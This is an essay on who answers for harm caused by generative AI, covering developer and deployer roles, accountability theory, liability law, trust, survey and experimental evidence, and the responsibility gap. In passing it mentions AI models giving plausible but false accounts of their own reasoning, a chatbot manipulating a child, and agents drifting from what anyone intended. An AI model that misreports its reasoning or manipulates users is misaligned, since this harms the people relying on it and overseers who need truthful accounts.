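# Accountability and Trust in Generative AI: Who Answers for Harm

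## What does it mean to be accountable for a generative AI system?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video in response to a request. Developers train it on very large collections of existing material, and it uses the patterns in that material to produce its output. South Korean law describes it similarly, as AI that mimics the structure and features of its input data, according to the law firm Cooley's guide *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Because a chatbot composes a new answer each time, it can give a false or dangerous one that no person wrote or approved. Accountability concerns who must then explain their conduct, to whom, and what consequences they could face.

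### From the developer to the person harmed

In an invented case, a laboratory trains a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task and be built into other firms' products. A pharmacy chain pays for access, adds its own instructions and leaflets, and puts the result on its website as an assistant that answers questions about medicines. A woman asks the assistant how much of a painkiller her elderly father can take. The answer is too high, she passes it on, and he ends up in hospital.

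The laboratory is the developer. The pharmacy chain is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own business. The daughter, who typed the question, is the user. Her father, who never saw the assistant or agreed to any terms of service, is the affected person. The laboratory, the pharmacy chain and the daughter form the value chain, which runs from making a model to using it.

In *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found good reasons to hold both developers and deployers accountable. Developers make the critical early decisions and know things about the model that nobody else does. Deployers choose where the model is used, which largely determines what harm a wrong answer can do. A deployer that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for its own purpose) also acts partly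 as a developer. Because developers and deployers know different things, NTIA wanted developers to tell deployers about the model's intended uses and deployers to report its actual effects back to developers.

A few years ago it was reasonable to look only at the team that built the application. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, recall that such teams mostly relied on cloud services and well-understood software libraries. Now they rely on models that laboratories revise without a published schedule and whose new abilities the laboratories themselves poorly understand. The pharmacy chain could test its assistant in March and be using a different version of the model in April. If the answers then change, an outsider may be unable to tell whether the chain's instructions or the laboratory's revision caused it. Nakao (2025),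 in *Accountability of Generative AI*, raises this difficulty about research on prompts.

These parties have different names in different laws. Under Article 3 of the EU AI Act, a "provider" develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A "deployer" is any person or body that uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A self-employed translator who uses a chatbot for paid work is therefore a deployer, though most people would say "user". The daughter is not a deployer. The pharmacy chain is both a deployer and a "downstream provider", because it built a system around another firm's model.

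South Korea divides businesses into those that develop and provide AI and those that build it into products or services. Cooley warns that these groups do not match the European ones. A summary by the Vietnamese legal outlet Phap luat Phat trien calls the second group "AI users", while a "user" is whoever receives the product or service. An "affected person" is defined separately. A reader who sees "user" in a statute has to check which of these it means.

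### The actor and the forum

When Mark Bovens set out to define accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he thought the word resembled "a dustbin filled with good intentions". Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht, was writing about European Union institutions, but scholars of AI have since adopted his definition. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

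The account must go to a particular forum, which can be a court, a regulator, a professional tribunal or a journalist. The obligation to give it can be informal, and so can the consequences, which range from fines to a ruined public image. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, so a company that defends itself in court and wins has still given a full account.

Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* contrasts this mechanism with accountability as a virtue, a good quality an organisation may have. A firm that calls itself accountable is usually claiming the virtue. Outsiders can check for the mechanism more easily than for the virtue, and three variations on the pharmacy case show how.

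Suppose first that the chain publishes a frank report of the incident on its website, explaining its conduct and perhaps trying to justify it. The chain chose to write the report, addressed it to nobody in particular and does not have to answer questions about it. Obligation, forum, questioning and judgement are all missing, although any bad publicity that followed would count as an informal consequence. If a statute required the chain to send the same text to a regulator with the power to question and penalise the chain, the report would become one step in a real accountability process.

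An audit comes closer to accountability. Suppose an outside auditor interviews the chain's engineers, examines their tests and concludes that the tests were inadequate, but has no power to impose sanctions. The only element of accountability in doubt is the possibility of consequences. Bovens notes that public auditors usually cannot enforce their findings either, and that parliaments apply the pressure for them. The chain's audit meets this last condition if it also goes to a regulator or a large customer who can act on it, but not if the chain is allowed to keep it private.

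In the third variation, the father sues and the chain pays him to stay silent, so its other customers learn nothing. The payment is a real consequence, but the explanation and the judgement are missing. Although his lawyers may have asked hard questions, no forum ruled on what the chain did.

Some would be less strict about the settlement. In *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi quote an earlier writer, Kaler, for whom the bare power to punish has, if anything, the better claim to be called accountability. They take a milder position, distinguishing four goals that accountability can serve: compliance with standards, reporting, oversight and enforcement. They call an arrangement that lacks one of these a surrogate, but think it still has some worth. That seems a fair description of all three variations, provided that nobody mistakes a surrogate for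 full accountability.

Their account centres on answerability, which they say rests on three conditions. The actor and the forum must recognise each other's authority, since otherwise any explanation is voluntary. The forum must be able to interrogate the actor, which rules out being accountable only to oneself. And the forum's scrutiny must limit the actor's delegated power.

They then break any accountability relation into seven questions, and illustrate them with a bank that uses AI to decide on loans:

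- What for? Granting a loan.
- About what? The algorithm that rates creditworthiness.
- Who is accountable? The bank.
- To whom? The customer.
- According to what? A standard that discriminatory data would breach.
- How? The customer requests an explanation.
- What follows? Possibly a revised decision.

The fifth question adds the most to Bovens's list of elements, which includes no standard for judging conduct. In the pharmacy case, a forum might compare the assistant with the printed leaflet, a competent pharmacist or the error rate of rival chatbots, and each comparison might lead to a different verdict. Novelli and colleagues allow for legal, ethical and technical standards, and admit that the boundaries between them are often blurred.

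### Why transparency is not enough

Bovens regards openness as a precondition for accountability, though companies and legislators often offer it as the route there. Publishing the information a forum needs does not create the forum. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Ananny and Crawford argue that people too easily equate seeing an algorithmic system with understanding and governing it, and they list ten limits to transparency as an ideal. Nakao, summarising them, gives an example of transparency doing harm, in which disclosure exposes how marginalised people resist those in power. *Transparent to whom?* concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable unless there are critical readers of what its owners disclose.

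Food labels, which advocates of AI disclosure often cite, can mislead even careful shoppers when labeling rules are not enforced. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines the record of these labels in the United States. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it secured only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

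Shen and colleagues see the same weakness in AB 2013, a California law that requires generative AI developers to post summaries of their training data. The law names no agency to enforce this duty and sets no common format, and outsiders who can only query the model have little means of verifying a summary. Honest disclosure may also help copyright owners to sue, so a developer can rationally choose to say too little and accept the penalty. Even accurate summaries would change little if readers could not understand them or had no better product to choose. Shen and colleagues want policy to equip journalists, academics and non-profit groups to interpret disclosures, which would supply the critical audience.

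Less information is reaching such an audience. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) cites a Stanford index that scores developers of large models on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025.

Nakao agrees that transparency is insufficient but worries about a deeper lack of it, because even experts cannot fully trace why a generative model produced a particular output. In one sense, then, nobody can answer for that output. This is less of a problem under Bovens's definition, which requires an actor to explain its own conduct. The pharmacy chain cannot explain why the model chose that number of tablets, but it can say which dosage questions it tested before launch, who approved the launch and what it did after the first complaint. The opacity is a bigger problem when a forum has to decide whether the fault began with the chain or with the laboratory.

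### Kinds of responsibility

"Responsible" has several meanings that are easy to confuse. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in distinguishing four: causal, role, moral and legal. Accountability in Bovens's sense is a fifth.

| Kind | What it means | In the pharmacy case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Being one of the causes of an event | The assistant's answer and the daughter's advice both contributed to the overdose |
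| Role responsibility | Having tasks or duties that come with a position | An engineer had the job of testing dosage answers |
| Moral responsibility | Deserving blame or praise | A manager knew of the wrong answers and launched anyway |
| Accountability | Having to explain one's conduct to a forum that can judge it, with possible consequences | The chain's directors must answer a regulator that can fine the chain |
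| Liability | Having a legal duty to pay or otherwise put things right | A court orders the chain to compensate the father |

Porter and colleagues suggest identifying causes with what lawyers call the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. Many things pass this test, including the daughter, who may be blameless, so being a cause is not enough to make someone morally responsible. Moral responsibility also requires that the person could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the outcome, and blame requires that they fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. People still hear "cause" as an accusation, and NHS England tells those who investigate patient safety incidents not to write the word at all because of its association with blame.

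An AI system can cause an outcome and have tasks. Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot have duties, be blamed or be liable, because no legal system treats it as a person and it cannot choose to act differently. Only people and organisations can therefore be responsible for the harm it causes. The "responsibility gap" is the problem of whether there can be harm for which none of them is responsible.

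Accountability and moral responsibility can also occur separately. Novelli and colleagues note that an organisation may have to answer for a collective failure in which no individual did anything blameworthy, and that a person may feel guilt that no forum ever examines. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a necessary condition of liability, but *What's my role?* (2024) points out an exception, since one can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the harm.

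### The legal vocabulary

Negligence is the ordinary claim for carelessness in common law countries such as England and the United States. According to Porter and colleagues, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the duty. The father would have to show that the chain owed care to people who might act on its dosage advice, that a reasonable pharmacy would have tested the assistant better, and that the inadequate testing caused his overdose, which is the kind of harm a duty about dosage advice exists to prevent. A contract would help him less, because contractual duties are owed almost entirely between the parties who signed, so he could seldom rely on what the laboratory promised the chain.

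Under strict liability, a victim does not have to prove carelessness. It applies here mainly to claims over defective products, where the victim must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A batch of pills made incorrectly has a manufacturing defect. If an AI assistant recommends doses without ever asking about age or kidney disease, every copy has the same flaw, so the claim is for a design defect, meaning that the design makes the product less safe than the law requires. Some legal systems judge this by the safety people are entitled to expect, and others by whether a safer design was available at a reasonable cost.

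Vicarious liability makes one party pay for a wrong that another committed. If a pharmacist on the chain's staff copies the assistant's answer into a letter without checking it, the chain, as employer, will normally pay for the pharmacist's negligence, however careful its directors were. The ordinary rule applies only when the wrongdoer can commit a legal wrong, and a chatbot can't because it is not a legal person. Under that rule, the chain is not vicariously liable for the chatbot's output alone, and the father would need another basis for his claim.

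When several parties are at fault, the law also determines how much the victim can collect from each. Suppose a court awards the father £100,000 and finds the chain 80% at fault and the laboratory 20%, and the chain has gone bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, he can collect the whole £100,000 from the laboratory, which may then try to recover £80,000 from the chain but will probably get little of it. Under proportionate liability, the laboratory pays him £20,000 and he bears the rest of the loss.

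## Does trust in generative AI depend on accountability?

The daughter in the pharmacy case could not tell whether the assistant's answer was safe. She had not seen the model's training data or the chain's tests, and reading them would probably not have helped her. She followed the advice anyway, much as people follow a doctor's. A common argument in AI policy is that she would have had better reason to do so if a company had to answer for the advice. It has four steps:

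1. To trust someone is to accept a risk that one cannot remove by checking.
2. Users cannot check a generative model, or the testing behind it, for themselves.
3. A company that must explain its conduct and pay for the harm it causes has a reason to take care.
4. Users who know that a company is accountable in this way therefore have grounds for trusting it, and for relying on the system it supplies.

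The link between trust and risk is widely accepted. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, quoted in *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020), observes that trust is redundant where the outcome is guaranteed.

The claim that users cannot check a model also has good support. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Michigan working paper by Carson, Luong and Seifert that reviews existing research, points out that companies disclose little about their training data and that the same question can bring different answers on different days. Users have no shared record of past answers like the edit history of a Wikipedia article.

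People cannot inspect a doctor's reasoning any more than a chatbot's. Carson and colleagues discuss the philosopher Ross's argument that people sensibly accept expert advice they do not understand, because social institutions vouch for the expert. Doctors need a degree and a licence, must follow a code of conduct, and can lose their licence for breaking that code. Few such institutions exist for chatbots. Under the argument from accountability, AI companies should therefore meet roughly the expectations that patients already have of doctors.

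Liability makes a product safer only if someone knows how to make it safer. *Liability's Blind Spot*, a law article about AI in healthcare, gives the example of a passenger getting into a car with a known defect. Someone will be liable if it crashes, but that hardly reassures the passenger if the car is too complex to fix. Liability may likewise do little to reassure users of a model whose developers do not understand its errors. But a company that cannot correct its assistant's answers about dosage can still block them, and liability gives it a reason to do so.

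The conclusion is about what users have reason to do, which may differ from what they do. O'Neill notes that deceivers often win trust and that trustworthy people are often refused it. She therefore wants trust to be well placed, and does not think more trust is good in itself. A warning that makes users more suspicious of an unreliable chatbot is an improvement. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a paper on labels for AI systems, likewise recommends that users' trust match how trustworthy a system is.

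### Trust and reliance

The moral philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance by how people can feel when things go wrong. A person can feel betrayed by a friend they trusted, but only disappointed when a lift they relied on breaks down. Baier explained the difference by goodwill, because trusting people means counting on them to care about us, which we don't expect of a lift.

Ryan applies this distinction to AI. He was responding to an expert group of the European Commission, which in 2019 called for trust in the technology itself as well as in the people and organisations behind it. He compares three accounts of trust:

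- On the rational account, trusting is predicting that someone will do what one needs, whatever their motive.
- On the affective account, the trusted person must also act out of goodwill.
- On the normative account, the trusted person has a commitment to honour and deserves blame for breaking it.

AI fits only the rational account, which Ryan thinks describes reliance rather than trust. AI has no feelings that could move it to act well, and nobody can hold it responsible. Unlike AI, people and organisations can be trusted. Users of the auction site eBay, for instance, rely on its algorithms but can trust the company to deal with fraud. Ryan also worries that calling AI trustworthy lets its makers disown responsibility for what it does. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* similarly treats talk of trusting AI as a metaphor for trusting those who design or use it.

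If the normative account is right, only a party that can deserve blame can be trusted, so trust and accountability are closely connected. But this conclusion depends on what the account means by "trust", and other philosophers use the word differently.

In *Trustworthy AI*, the philosophers Kelp and Simion (2024) defend trust in AI itself. They hold that something is trustworthy if it is disposed to meet its obligations, and that anything with a function can have obligations of a kind. A heart's function is to pump blood, so there are facts about how it should work, even though it has no goodwill. AI systems have functions too. According to *Beyond the algorithm*, which summarises the theory, some functions come from the designer's intentions and others from a history of successful performance.

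Kelp and Simion answer the point about betrayal with an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. John brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His colleagues can predict that he will and may be disappointed if he stops, but they cannot feel betrayed, because he never owed them sandwiches. Betrayal therefore seems to require an expectation about what someone *ought* to do. People can have such expectations of a machine with a function, so perhaps a machine can betray them. If it can't, everyone who speaks of trusting a car is mistaken, and Baier's followers need to explain why the mistake is so common. Kelp and Simion also give a practical reason for their view, that patients who distrust a diagnostic system may refuse to use it, even if it detects some cancers better than doctors do.

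Carter and Nyrup object that Kelp and Simion's account makes trustworthiness too easy to achieve. For example, YouTube's recommender system might fulfil its function of keeping people watching while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion accept that the system would be trustworthy for keeping people watching, but not for preventing false beliefs, which is not its function.

Kelp and Simion's answer is less helpful for a general-purpose model, which has no single function. The pharmacy chain turned the model into an adviser on medicines, so what the assistant should have said about the painkiller depends on what the chain set it up to do. The assistant also cannot compensate the father or explain the chain's decisions. Even on their theory, people harmed by AI need a person or company to answer for the harm. But the theory does allow users to trust a system with a good record before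 they know who that person or company is.

### Does accountability replace trust?

Ryan retells a story about a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can rely on him to treat them well, but they don't trust him. The same seems to apply to an AI company that tests its chatbot only because it fears being sued. On this view, accountability makes trust unnecessary but doesn't justify it.

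The objection succeeds if trust requires goodwill, but the daughter needed a safe dose and a pharmacy chain that would take seriously its duty to check, whether or not it cared about her. Fear of sanctions guarantees neither, because lawsuits can fail and regulators can miss things. She would still be accepting a risk, with the company's accountability as a reason to accept it. Whether she has that reason matters more than whether her attitude is called trust or well-founded reliance.

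She would also have to believe that the courts and regulators do their job. *The Sanction of Authority* (2021) links public trust in AI to the rules and institutions around it, and suggests that certification can help if it is backed by a genuine audit. The public would then have to trust the auditors, which may be easier than trusting the AI itself, since a journalist can expose a lax auditor without understanding how a neural network works.

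O'Neill herself warned that heavy auditing can damage trust. In the BBC's Reith Lectures of 2002, published as *A Question of Trust*, she argued that targets and audits in British public services were distorting the work of teachers, doctors and other professionals. People who must keep proving their performance may concentrate on whatever the auditors measure, and constant checking spreads suspicion. She wanted a more intelligent form of accountability, in which independent people with enough time and experience judge the work and report on it. Her examples were professionals whose sense of duty an audit might weaken. AI companies sell products for profit, so auditing them may do less harm, but they too could learn to satisfy a checklist without making their models safer.

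*Liability's Blind Spot* raises a similar concern about lawsuits. People who insist on their rights signal that they do not trust the other side, and constant talk of liability may convince patients that medical AI is dangerous. Patients might also suspect that its makers designed it to avoid lawsuits, the way doctors sometimes order needless tests to protect themselves. These effects are plausible, but the article gives no data on how often they occur.

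The article's preferred model is aviation, where investigators look for the causes of an accident and crew members can speak frankly without fear of punishment. Insurance or an industry fund compensates the victims. People must still explain their actions to investigators who can question them, so this approach keeps much of what Bovens means by accountability. It removes the threat of punishment for honest mistakes, which is a narrower change than the article's attack on liability suggests.

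The article also recommends certification, which shows buyers that a product has met a standard without suggesting that something has gone wrong. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for certifying AI, concedes that a certificate may change little if buyers do not care about it. It therefore proposes combining certification with legal minimums and technical standards.

### Do people simply trust what works?

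A driver trusts a satnav simply because it has worked before, and seldom wonders who would pay if it gave a wrong direction. Kelp and Simion similarly say that people trust a car because it is nearly new, well maintained and from a good brand, and distrust a neighbour's old car that has not passed a safety test in years. The safety test complicates the example, though, because part of the driver's evidence that a car works comes from an inspector.

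For many uses of generative AI, a good track record is reason enough to rely on it. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, and a manager can judge a draft letter by reading it. A woman who asks an AI what dose of a painkiller to give her father has no comparable test. Unless she asks a pharmacist, she will learn of an error only when he becomes ill. The case for accountability is therefore strongest where mistakes are serious and hard for the user to notice.

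Carson and colleagues explain why people may trust a chatbot without good evidence that it works. People tend to apply their social habits to computers, and a system that holds a conversation encourages this. They also think of machines as objective, so they give a computer's statement more authority than a stranger's. Neither tendency depends on whether the answers are correct. One study in their review found that people followed an AI system's advice even when it contradicted their own judgement and other information they had.

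Chatbots carry risks that users seldom see. Companies advertise their models as powerful sources of information, then disclaim responsibility for errors in terms of service that few people read. No professional body disciplines a chatbot for bad advice. Carson and colleagues recommend making companies liable for harm, including harm that occurs because users misunderstand a system's limits, and placing warnings where users cannot miss them. Their accuracy figures come from older models. Newer models make far fewer mistakes, which is a good reason to rely on them more, but their improved accuracy does not help users recognise the remaining errors.

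People can evidently trust a product without knowing who is accountable for it, so accountability is not a psychological requirement for trust. It could still increase trust, or help people judge which products deserve it.

### What surveys show

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) at the University of Melbourne conducted the largest survey on the subject, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, with the accounting firm KPMG, which helped to fund it. They surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, recruited from representative online panels between November 2024 and mid-January 2025.

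Of these people, 54% were wary of trusting AI, yet 66% used it regularly. The researchers asked whether various assurances would make them more willing to trust an AI system:

| Assurance | Agreed they would be more willing to trust |
|---|---|
| People can opt out of having their data used | 86% |
| Someone monitors accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| Organisations train employees in safe use | 84% |
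| A human can correct or override the output | 84% |
| Laws or policies govern responsible use | 84% |
| The system meets international standards | 83% |
| It is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82% |
| An independent third party vouches for the system | 74% |

Clear accountability drew 82% support, but almost every other assurance drew about the same. This suggests that people approve of safeguards in general and does not single out accountability. Respondents were also predicting their own attitudes. It is easy to agree that accountability would help, and people may not look for it when they choose a chatbot.

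Gillespie and colleagues also estimated how strongly different factors predicted trust when considered together. The institutional factor had the largest weight, at 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge of AI and −0.08 for perceived risks. This factor combined the belief that current laws make AI safe with confidence that companies, governments and other bodies will use AI in the public interest.

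This fits the argument from accountability, but it is a correlation. The researchers call these factors "drivers" of trust, although people who already trust AI may think better of AI companies and the law as a result. People can also have confidence in an organisation without knowing that it must answer to anyone. Because 83% of respondents were not aware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country, most people's opinion of whether the law protects them must rest on a general impression.

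How much people use AI is a poor measure of how much they trust it. In 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%. But trust in AI at work fell meaningfully in 10 of those countries, and in Brazil it dropped from 77% to 56% of employees. The researchers suspect that employees had encountered more errors and adjusted their expectations. If so, some of the decline was an improvement in O'Neill's sense, because trust had moved closer to how trustworthy the tools were.

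A later survey by Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, asked who should deal with the potential harms of generative AI. The researchers recruited 960 people in the United States, nearly all in August 2025, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant first considered a situation involving an imaginary chatbot called Waso, such as asking it for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy. Participants then named the responsible parties in their own words, and could name several:

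- 48.9% named regulators and government bodies.
- 46.7% named AI companies.
- 29.5% thought the work should be a shared effort.
- 11.6% named end users.
- 7.1% named the general public.

Participants often thought AI companies were best placed to prevent harm because they had built the systems, and wanted governments to make sure the companies did so. In this arrangement, companies resemble an actor answering to a forum, with governments as the forum. The few participants who named users mostly wanted them to check the output and not rely on it too much. An earlier American survey, which Li and colleagues cite, found that people gave significantly more responsibility to governments and individuals than to corporations, so the public's view may depend on how researchers ask the question.

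The sample was not representative. About 85% of participants had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of American adults in a Pew Research Center survey. Li and colleagues also asked about duties, not trust, so their results cannot show whether people would trust a chatbot more if its maker were accountable.

Participants readily mentioned false or poor answers, which they could see, but rarely mentioned improper data collection or a company's silence about a model's limits. This also supports the claim that users cannot check a model for themselves. If users don't notice such problems, they can't demand an explanation, so someone with access to the company has to do it for them.

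### What experiments show

An experiment could show more than a survey about whether trust depends on accountability. Researchers could give two groups the same chatbot, tell only one group that the company must pay for harmful errors, and compare how much each group trusts the answers. The experiments closest to this design leave out part of it.

Some researchers have tested labels that mark an AI system as trustworthy, and their findings conflict. *Bridging the Communication Gap* cites one study in which labels increased trust and another, by Wischnewski and colleagues, that found no evidence that they did. A label also gives little information about who will answer for harm unless a real audit and real penalties back it.

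*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI assistant supported a human academic adviser. Participants rated their trust in the adviser, in the assistant and in the two as a team. Their ratings suggested that they held the human responsible, but the researchers did not ask them about responsibility directly. The experiment detected no effect on trust in the AI, which may be because the researchers did not vary how reliable the AI was.

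In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), Liu and Wu varied who was responsible for the diagnosis. They describe a critical lack of causal evidence on how such arrangements affect doctors' decisions. Between December 2025 and January 2026, they randomly assigned 105 licensed doctors in China to four groups. They analysed the results of the 96 who passed attention checks, 24 in each group. Three groups read a statement dividing responsibility between the doctor and the AI's developers, while the control group read none. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases, received advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and could revise the diagnosis if the AI disagreed.

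The researchers measured accuracy and also the gap between a doctor's confidence and actual success, where zero is a perfect match:

| Arrangement | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Full responsibility made no clear difference to either measure. Perhaps the doctors in the control group already assumed they were responsible, as they would be in a hospital. Equal responsibility significantly worsened the match between confidence and accuracy. Accuracy also fell by almost ten percentage points, although in groups this small the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.07). A likely explanation is that people take less care when they believe someone else shares the blame.

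The dynamic arrangement did best on both measures, with statistically significant differences from the control group. Liu and Wu attribute its success to reminders of responsibility when doctor and AI disagreed. But the experiment cannot distinguish the effect of responsibility from the effect of any prompt to look again at that moment, which might have worked as well.

These results suggest that the way a hospital divides responsibility can change how carefully its doctors use AI, and that simply giving doctors more responsibility may achieve nothing. Because the study tested only doctors, it does not show whether developers take more care when they must answer for harm. It also does not show how the different arrangements affected trust, since Liu and Wu measured the doctors' trust in AI only before the cases began.

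## Why is it hard to say who is responsible for an AI harm?

The people and companies that contributed to the father's overdose in the pharmacy case are easy to list, but it is much harder to decide which of them should answer for it. Many people helped build the assistant, nobody chose its answer, the cause of the error is hard to trace, and no company controls the whole system. These difficulties often occur together, but they have different causes and need different remedies.

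### Many contributors

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were weakening accountability. One reason was the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Her examples included the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Elish (2019) recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a software error made the machine report that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians gave patients the radiation again. So many programmers and executives had worked on the machine that it was hard to see what the key individuals had done.

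The pharmacy assistant could fail in the same way. Suppose a contractor wrote sample medical answers for the laboratory without mentioning age, and an engineer tested only questions about younger adults. A manager at the chain then shortened the leaflets, and a lawyer decided that a general warning was enough. Each decision was small and defensible, but the overdose might not have happened if any one of them had been different.

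Nissenbaum named three other barriers to accountability. People accept bugs as inevitable and blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. These are habits and business practices, so they can change. The problem of many hands is less serious when everyone works for the same organisation, because a court or regulator can hold the organisation to account without identifying which employee was at fault.

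### Outputs that nobody chose

Machines that learn raise a different difficulty, which Matthias described in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they knowingly and freely control. With an ordinary product, the instructions transfer control from the manufacturer to the owner. A person who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no one expects that.

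A machine that learns upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The delay doesn't prove that anyone built the lift badly, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, in which nobody has enough control over a machine's action to take responsibility for it.

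Unlike the lift, most chatbots use a model that does not change between releases, so the developer can test the same model that people will use. But the developer cannot test every conversation. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, estimates that GPT-4, a model now out of use, had about 10<sup>640,000</sup> possible full-length prompts. The developer may have tried thousands of dosage questions without trying the daughter's. It could still foresee the general kind of error, because a wrong dose is an obvious risk when a system answers questions about medicines.

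*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that the user of an AI agent sets the goal, but the agent works out how to achieve it, sometimes with help from other agents. The agent's behaviour can also drift over many interactions. As a result, it may do something nobody wanted, though people disagree about whether to call such an agent "rogue".

### Causes that are hard to trace

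A model's safety can change considerably from one version to the next. Hilbert cites KORA, a set of child-safety tests for AI models. On its measure of emotional grooming and manipulation, GPT-5.2 scored 90% for safety, and GPT-5.4, released three months later, scored 77%. If a supplier changes the model behind a firm's homework chatbot without notice and the chatbot then manipulates a child, investigators may never find the cause unless someone recorded which version produced the conversation.

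In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say it is uncertain whether existing liability law can deal adequately with AI harms. They note that harms can be difficult to trace to specific design choices, especially since companies do not publish full information about how they manage risks. Responsibility is also spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and the growing use of agents with less human oversight adds to the uncertainty. Victims can still sue under existing law, but they may struggle to show which decision caused the harm. Asking the model does not solve this problem because, as Reed and colleagues point out, it will give a plausible account of its reasoning that may have no connection with the truth.

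Fine-tuning makes it even harder to trace responsibility for a harm. If a car crashes because of a faulty brake, engineers can remove the brake and examine it. American product law relies on being able to separate components this way. A component's supplier is liable only if the component is defective, if fitting it into the product makes it defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in fitting it. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue that fine-tuning changes the model itself, so nobody can cleanly separate the laboratory's work from the deployer's. They expect longer and more expensive lawsuits as courts examine each modification. Investigators could learn something by comparing how the original and fine-tuned models answer the same question, but only if the laboratory has kept the original and lets them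 use it.

### A chain that no company controls

Nissenbaum was writing about software that usually came from one organisation, sometimes with components from others. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that this description is out of date, because companies now build products from services that other companies continue to run and revise. These products work only while data passes between them. Even a home thermostat may depend on data from a national weather service, which in turn depends on readings from thermometers that other people run.

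One of their examples is copywriting software built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Suppose a customer uses it to write an advertisement, and the advertisement falsely accuses a rival of selling unsafe toys. The software company could change the instructions it gave the model, but only OpenAI could change the model itself, and OpenAI knew nothing of the advertisement. The customer could have refused to publish it but had no say in how either company built its part.

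Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what each company can see the "accountability horizon". A company may know little about others only one or two steps away. Developers and deployers therefore know different things, as NTIA noted. Reed and colleagues add that deployers are often smaller and less technically skilled than developers, and that users may not know about weaknesses the developer has already found.

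Better communication would solve only part of this. A company may keep a risk secret for commercial reasons, or may not know that it has created one. Some risks also arise only from a combination of things that wouldn't be dangerous alone. For example, the chain's leaflets might put the warning for older patients on the last page, while the model relies mostly on the beginning of a long document.

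A review on the legal site Jotwell of work by Cobbe and colleagues concludes that people can often not legitimately hold any single entity accountable. Cobbe and colleagues are more cautious, and accept that one organisation will sometimes be the right one to hold to account. Outsiders may not even know which companies to consider, because, according to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), researchers have documented few of the relationships between them.

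Distance from the harm does not excuse the developer. Wang and colleagues would keep developers responsible for some downstream harms, because developers control the models they release and have great power over the companies that depend on them. Wang and colleagues recognise that the law is reluctant to blame the makers of general-purpose tools, such as telephone makers, who are not held responsible for crimes planned by phone. But unlike a telephone, which only carries what people say, the assistant composed the dosage advice.

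### Where the blame goes instead

When responsibility is unclear, people often blame whoever was closest to the accident. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, this person absorbs the blame for an automated system they barely controlled, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on this plane. The autopilot then disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane, and two of them had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane hit the water less than five minutes after the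 sensors froze. The official report also mentioned training and the feedback the pilots received from the aircraft, but American headlines focused on the pilots.

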